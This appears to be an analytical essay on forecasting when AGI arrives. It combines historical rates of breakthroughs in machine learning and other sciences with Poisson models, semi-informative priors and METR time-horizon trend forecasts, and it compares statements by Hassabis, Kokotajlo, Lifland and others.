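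Better evidence comes from who did the work and how much else they solved. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of mathematics papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 named open problems in them. According to the papers, 103 remained open and 93 were partly solved, so up to 521 were solved. A language model sorted the problems, nobody checked the solutions for the review, and many of the problems were new or obscure. Even so, a list of famous conjectures would show almost none of this activity.

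Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). In a trial called First Proof, AI models solved more than half of a set of research problems, with varying amounts of human help (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). More people are involved too, and the Quanta article gives the example of Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and became one of the most active contributors to a website on Erdős's problems.

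The 1% rate measures what human mathematicians achieved per calendar year, without adjusting for how many of them there were or what tools they had. If AI multiplied the work on each conjecture by ten and the chance of solving it rose in proportion, the average wait for a solution would fall from 100 years to 10. More data from before 2025 could not have revealed this change, even if it made the estimate of the old rate more precise.

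In an earlier essay, Gowers predicted that computers would become good enough at proving theorems during the next century to transform mathematical research. He inferred the direction of the change from how mathematicians work, but this did not give him a useful estimate of when it would happen.

The same objection applies to machine learning, even to a rate taken from the field's own history, because people made all six advances on the middle list. The objection is weaker here for now, because a computer can check a proof but not a new direction for machine learning. A conjecture also gives an AI system a precise target. Nobody could have set the Transformer as a problem in 2016, because working out what to build was a large part of the work. Where researchers can name the missing piece and test it easily, the mathematics of 2026 is probably a better guide than the mathematics of 1900 to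 2020.

### Weighing the classes

The case for using base rates from other fields is that they restrain wishful forecasts. People who work in a field can usually describe the next breakthrough convincingly, and they are rarely embarrassed when it hasn't arrived a few years later. Quantum physicists knew that Bohr's model of the atom was incomplete, yet the next advance on the list took eleven years. The longest gap on the middle list for machine learning is six years. Other fields also provide more events than machine learning can. Clancy argues that if most kinds of innovation have become harder, as falling research productivity suggests, science should have become harder too, and the same reasoning extends to machine learning.

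The argument against borrowing these base rates is that machine learning is unusual. Its researchers can adopt any design that performs well, whereas physicists have to find out how nature works. They can also test a small idea in days, and companies fund the promising ones very quickly. A commenter on *Science is getting harder* pointed out that the field's groundbreaking papers are technically rather simple, and that their potential impact is far beyond what anyone plausibly predicted ten years earlier. These differences are a good reason to give other sciences less weight, but not to ignore them. Machine learning researchers had most of these advantages between 2005 and 2024, yet the middle list has only six advances.

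An analyst can combine the classes by discounting the outside ones:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n + \sum_i w_i n_i}{T + \sum_i w_i T_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of advances in machine learning over $T$ years, $n_i$ is the number in outside class $i$ over $T_i$ years, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that class. With a weight of 1, a year of physics counts as much as a year of machine learning as evidence, and with a weight of 0, physics is ignored.

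A simple way to set each weight is to start at 1 and halve it for every important difference from machine learning. Quantum physics has three such differences: it studies nature, tests ideas slowly and grows slowly. Its weight is therefore 1/8. The weight for molecular biology might be 1/4, because molecular biologists also build things and their list contains several tools. The halving is arbitrary, but it requires an analyst to state the differences before seeing how they affect the answer. The last column uses the same Bayesian formula and Jeffreys prior as before.

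| Evidence | Weighted advances | Weighted years | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning alone | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 77% |
| With fertile periods of both sciences | 8.5 | 31.9 | 0.27 | 73% |
| With both sciences through 2020 | 10.5 | 54.4 | 0.19 | 62% |

Doubling both weights in the last row lowers the rate to 0.17 and the five-year chance to 57%. The longer periods are the better choice because they depend less on someone having noticed a golden age. They suggest lowering the middle rate from 0.3 to about 0.2.

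The conjectures and the technological jumps work better as separate checks than as inputs to this formula, because their rates are per problem and per trend, not per field. The lists of discoveries, jumps and conjectures have different selection problems, but almost all of them record the work of people without AI researchers to help them. Clancy's defence of combining several imperfect measures, "I think they are not the same holes", therefore applies only partly here. The pooled 0.2 is a rate for human research, and any allowance for AI labour has to be made on top of it.

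## Turning a rate into a forecast of when advanced AI arrives

AGI may need several more advances, not just one. If advances arrive as a Poisson process at rate $\lambda$, the chance that at least $k$ of them arrive within $t$ years is

$$P(N_t \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(\lambda t)^i e^{-\lambda t}}{i!}$$

The sum is the chance of getting too few advances. If two advances are needed and they arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of none in five years is 22% and the chance of exactly one is 33%, which leaves a 44% chance of at least two. Over ten years, the chance of at least two is 80%. The median wait is 5.6 years, about a year less than the mean of 6.7 years (two divided by 0.3), because a few very long waits raise the mean.

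| List | Rate per year | At least two in five years | At least two in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1 | 9% | 26% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 44% | 80% |
| Wide | 1.0 | 96% | Over 99% |

The number of advances still needed and the rate of advances must use the same definition of an advance, or the result is meaningless. Someone who thinks AGI needs two more ideas as big as the Transformer, but uses the wide rate, will calculate a 96% chance of reaching it within five years when the right figure is 9%. This mistake is easy to make because people who talk about missing breakthroughs seldom say how big a breakthrough has to be.

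The advances also have to be relevant to advanced AI. Only four of the six advances on the middle list led to today's reasoning models, since diffusion models make pictures and layer-by-layer pretraining has fallen out of use. Counting only those four gives a rate of 0.2 a year and lowers the five-year chance of two more such advances to 26%.

### Uncertainty about the rate and the number needed

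Averaging over the possible rates changes the forecast only slightly. With the Jeffreys prior used earlier, the chance of no advance in five years is 23.4%. The chance of exactly one is 6.5 × 5/25 times that, or 30.5%, and the chance of two or more is 46%. The chance of at least two advances within ten years falls from 80% to 77%. Long waits are affected most. The chance of fewer than two advances in twenty years rises from 1.7% to 4.7%.

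Uncertainty about the number needed matters more. If $q_k$ is the probability that AGI needs exactly $k$ more advances, the forecast is

$$P = \sum_k q_k\, P(N_t \ge k)$$

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI needs no further advance and a 60% chance that it needs two. The probability that any needed advances are made within five years is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.44, or about 67%, and the ten-year probability is 88%. If the 60% is instead split equally among one, two and five advances, the five-year probability falls only slightly, to 65%, but the ten-year probability falls to 79%.

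These are the chances that every idea needed for AGI exists, but developers would still have to build and train the system. If that takes two years after the last advance, a five-year forecast leaves three years for the advances, and the chance of two advances drops from 44% to 23%.

### Advances in order and in parallel

The formula fits advances that have to come in order, where nobody can start on the second until the first is finished. If researchers can work on both at once, the wait is the longer of two separate waits instead of their sum. When each has its own rate $\mu$, the chance that both arrive within $t$ years is

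$$\left(1 - e^{-\mu t}\right)^2$$

If researchers can work on two required advances at once instead of one after the other, and each arrives at a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of having both within five years rises from 44% to 60%. But 0.3 a year is the rate for the whole field. If splitting the effort halves the rate for each advance, the chance falls to 28%, because half the effort keeps going to the first problem after it is solved. In practice researchers would move to the remaining problem, which brings the chance back to 44%.

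The history of the field suggests that the order of advances matters to some extent. Reasoning models depended on good language models, which depended on the Transformer, which used residual connections. The advances that researchers now describe as missing, such as better memory and learning after training, look easier to pursue in parallel.

### Forecasts built from lists of insights

In 2018 the Median Group published a model of this kind. Its researchers listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and who had discovered them. A user guessed what share of the necessary insights people had already found, and the model calculated how long the rest would take. The model gave no single central date because the result depended on the user's guess.

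The model's main assumption is that progress comes from insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the claim that better allocation of computing power "alone will not be enough" unless computing itself improves radically. That claim now looks too strong, since growth in computing power probably contributed more than better methods to the progress of language models up to 2023. The Median Group separately made a rough estimate of whether deep reinforcement learning could produce AGI. The estimate depended partly on how much harder real life is than the board game Go, which is difficult to guess.

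A simple version with a constant rate shows how much depends on the user's guess. If people have found a share $f$ of the insights in $T$ years, the rest will take

$$T \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

Counting from 1956 to 2018 gives a $T$ of 62 years. A user who thought half of the insights had been discovered would expect to wait another 62 years. The expected wait would be about 16 years if they thought 80% had been discovered, and about 7 years if they thought 90% had. The number of insights on the list cancels out, so a longer and more careful list wouldn't change the central date, though it could show whether the rate had been steady.

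Metaculus asked whether conceptual insights would keep growing linearly in 2019. One year is far too short to tell, because even at a constant average rate of one insight a year, 37% of years would have none and 8% would have three or more. Metaculus asked two other questions in the same batch that were much easier to settle: how few years of gameplay an AI system would need to reach a given standard at the video game *Dota*, and how few frames of Atari games a system would need to match a basic deep Q-network.

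Scott Alexander made a more recent forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, from a list of six advances that runs from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning in 2024. Alexander applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The Transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for another advance of that size. For an advance the size of deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

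This amounts to Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, with time counted from the last such advance. It gives a 25% chance of an advance like the Transformer within three years and of one like deep learning within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the chance of AGI by the early 2030s.

The argument works reasonably well if AGI needs only one more big advance, because the strict rate of 0.1 a year also gives a 25% chance of one within about three years. If AGI needs two, the strict rate gives only a 4% chance of both in that time. Lindy's Law also makes long delays more likely. It gives a 23% chance that the next Transformer-sized advance takes more than thirty years, compared with 5% at the strict rate.

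Alexander thinks the real wait will probably be shorter, partly because AI companies have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling works. If scaling stalled, they would try the many proposals they already have, and Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion". This is plausible for ideas that already exist in rough form. But researchers can stay stuck for a long time even when they know it. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, and until 2006 researchers believed that deep networks were too hard to train. The field had far fewer people and far less computing power then, which weakens the comparison.

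### Semi-informative priors

The forecaster who goes into isolation in 1956 comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). As Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, the report treats each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI, rather than counting advances. The only evidence it uses is how much effort has gone into the research and that every trial so far has failed.

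Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of AI research without success, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule also implies that AI research had a 50% chance of success in its first year. Davidson instead chooses a first-year probability using reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. Davidson favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

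With a first-trial probability of $1/X$ and the simplest version of the prior, the chance of success in the next $m$ years after $n$ failures works out as

$$\frac{m}{X + n - 1 + m}$$

For $X$ = 300, $n$ = 64 and $m$ = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%. Setting $X$ to 2 gives the 20% from Laplace's rule.

Davidson also defined a trial as a percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power of the largest AI systems, instead of a period of time. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contain many more trials, which raises the chance of advanced AI by then. The last column uses the high first-trial probability and starts counting in 2000 instead of 1956.

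| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18% by 2036. Davidson acknowledges setting the weights by intuition.

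The report also includes versions in which AGI requires several achievements, either together or in sequence. These lower the chance of AGI in the first decades of research but give similar results for 2036, because they include no assumption about how many achievements are already complete. A forecaster who counts advances does assume a number, which is a large part of why the two methods give different results.

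Six more years without AGI barely change the calendar version's forecast. With $n$ = 70 and ten years left, the chance by 2036 is 2.6%, and it has fallen mainly because less time remains. By design, the method excludes the most important events since 2021, such as AI systems writing most of the code at leading companies and helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be updated on such evidence.

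If a forecaster thinks the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 8% becomes 47%. Davidson's low estimate rises from 1% to 9%, and his high estimate from 18% to 69%. The 2021 estimate is therefore out of date as a forecast, but the choice of prior makes a large difference even to someone who finds the recent evidence very strong.

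### Forecasts that extend a smooth trend

Most detailed forecasts now extend a measured trend instead of counting advances. The best known is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

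Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that horizon would take about 16.3 more doublings. If the pace held steady, they would take 73 months, until April 2031.

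But Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would get faster, each taking 10% less time than the one before. The same 16.3 doublings would then take 37 months, ending in April 2028. An infinite number of doublings would take 45 months, since 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45. The assumed shape of the curve therefore moves the date by three years, before accounting for AI's help with research.

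The second method starts from the date when AI systems master a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time to close seven remaining gaps, such as working on huge codebases or without ready-made tests. Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps must close in order. Lifland's median estimates for the seven add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of two professional forecasters to 75. None of the gaps is a missing idea, and the forecast assumes that ordinary progress will close them all, with only a few months allowed for unknown difficulties.

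The first method gave a median of 2027, though Lifland's 80% interval ran to 2039. A month later, Lifland revised the median to 2029. In December 2025 the team replaced the model, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the median for full coding automation about three to five years later. With Lifland's median settings, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The table shows what caused this five-year shift.

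| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can automate coding fully | 2 years |
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and related inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a limit | 1 year |

Most of this change came from correcting the model, not from new evidence about AI. The old version left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much partly capable AI would speed up progress. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected to substantial errors in press reports about the revision. It is easy to confuse a model's output with its maker's overall opinion. Lifland's own median in April 2025, for example, was 2030, not 2027.

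The forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Swings of this size, in both directions within a year, suggest how uncertain smooth-trend forecasts are. These forecasts are still more informative about the next two or three years than the 2018 and 2021 models, because they use data on what AI systems can do.

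### When a missing idea would break the trend

A smooth trend makes sense when progress is the total of many small, fairly independent advances. If a forecaster expects $n$ advances of equal size, the standard deviation of the total is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its average. With 100 advances, the standard deviation is 10% of the average, so the total is quite predictable even though nobody can predict any single advance. With the 1.5 advances that the middle list implies for five years, the standard deviation is 82% of the average.

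Extending a trend to forecast AGI also works only if reaching the chosen threshold would mean that AGI had arrived. A time horizon measured on self-contained software tasks could keep doubling for years without any system learning from its experience on the job. If AGI requires that ability, and the ability requires a new idea, the trend could reach the threshold on schedule without AGI arriving. Studying the trend more closely wouldn't reveal the problem, because the tests don't measure that ability.

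People who understand a process can sometimes see where its trend will end. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives airspeed records as an example: a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach a limit at about 3,500 km/h. Without such knowledge, the post again recommends Lindy's Law, and the *AI 2027* team uses a similar rule for its own trend. METR's data start in 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, so the rule gives it a 58% chance (7/12) of lasting another five years.

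A forecaster can combine the two approaches. Suppose the trend gives a 70% chance that AI will be good enough within five years at everything that doesn't depend on a missing idea. If this is independent of the earlier 67% chance that all the needed ideas will exist by then, the overall chance is about 47%. In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo also raises the possibility of modeling new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. At the strict rate, the chance of at least one such change in five years is 39%.

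### How many breakthroughs researchers think remain

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given one of the few numerical estimates. In January he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). The candidates were continual learning (learning after training), better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but leaned towards thinking something new was needed. An unofficial summary of another interview, TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, describes the breakthroughs as "transformer-level", which would put them on the strict list.

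In January Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, his estimate became "very likely within five years" in April, three to five years in June, and two to three years in October.

Hassabis's number of breakthroughs and his date are hard to reconcile with the historical rate. For the median wait to be 2.5 years, Transformer-level advances would have to arrive at 0.28 a year if AGI needs one more and 0.67 a year if it needs two, roughly three to seven times the strict rate. Hassabis may know of unpublished work that is nearly finished, expect AI to speed up research, or now think that fewer breakthroughs are needed. Any of these could be right, but a forecaster who adopts both his number and his date is also assuming a much higher rate.

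Kokotajlo is closer to the view that no further breakthrough is needed, at least to automate AI research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limits of current systems, and thought human-level versions of both might be only a few years away. But Kokotajlo also thought that much larger versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research without them, and that new paradigms would follow soon afterwards. On this view, AGI still needs new ideas, but this doesn't delay it much because AI finds them.

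Others think the current approach is wrong in some basic way. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to use deep learning but not large language models, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Auryth's blog post *Beyond scaling* reports that LeCun has bet $1.03 billion against the current kind of language model, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper, calls the present "the age of research".

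Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that developers can't turn a language model into a real continual learner by training it further. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader replied that models already change their weights during reinforcement learning, and that companies freeze them before release for practical reasons. If that is right, continual learning may be an engineering problem that no list of fundamental advances would include. Byrnes's supporters answered that a system has to have the right design from the start.

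Very few of these statements are specific enough to score. Kokotajlo's are the most specific, because they attach probabilities to dates, including a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, and the automated coder has a fairly clear definition. Byrnes's claim would fail if someone built a continual learner from an existing language model, though people would first have to agree on a test. LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever give a direction but no number or date in these accounts.

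Hassabis's dates can be scored only if people agree on what AGI is. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, jokes that a rival's AGI had already arrived the month before. Hassabis's own standard is much higher and includes original scientific thought. Under the proposed "Einstein test", an AI system would be given only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and would have to produce Einstein's results of 1905, such as special relativity. The test is concrete, but so little text survives from before 1901 that a failure might only show a shortage of training data. The estimate of one or two breakthroughs is even harder to score, because it can't be checked until AGI exists, and even then people would argue about which advances had been necessary.

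### Which input moves the date most

The next table starts from a case where two advances are needed and they arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, counted from the end of 2026. It then changes one input at a time. The last column gives the year by which there is an even chance that everything needed is in place.

| Input | Within five years | Within ten years | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 44% | 80% | 2032 |
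| Strict rate (0.1) | 9% | 26% | 2043 |
| Wide rate (1.0) | 96% | Over 99% | 2028 |
| One advance needed | 78% | 95% | 2029 |
| Five advances needed | 2% | 18% | 2042 |
| 40% chance that none is needed | 67% | 88% | 2029 |
| Rate lowered to 0.2, as other sciences suggest | 26% | 59% | 2035 |
| Rate doubled to 0.6 by AI researchers | 80% | 98% | 2029 |
| Advances in parallel, each at 0.3 | 60% | 90% | 2031 |
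| Advances arriving in pairs | 53% | 78% | 2031 |
| Rate uncertain (Jeffreys prior) | 46% | 77% | 2032 |
| Two years from last advance to AGI | 23% | 69% | 2034 |

Changing the size of the advances needed shifts the median by fifteen years, from 2028 to 2043, and changing their number shifts it by thirteen. No other change shifts it by more than about three years. Size and number together describe how much is still missing from current AI systems. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend more of it on describing what is missing, and how big an idea would be needed to supply it, than on refining the rate.
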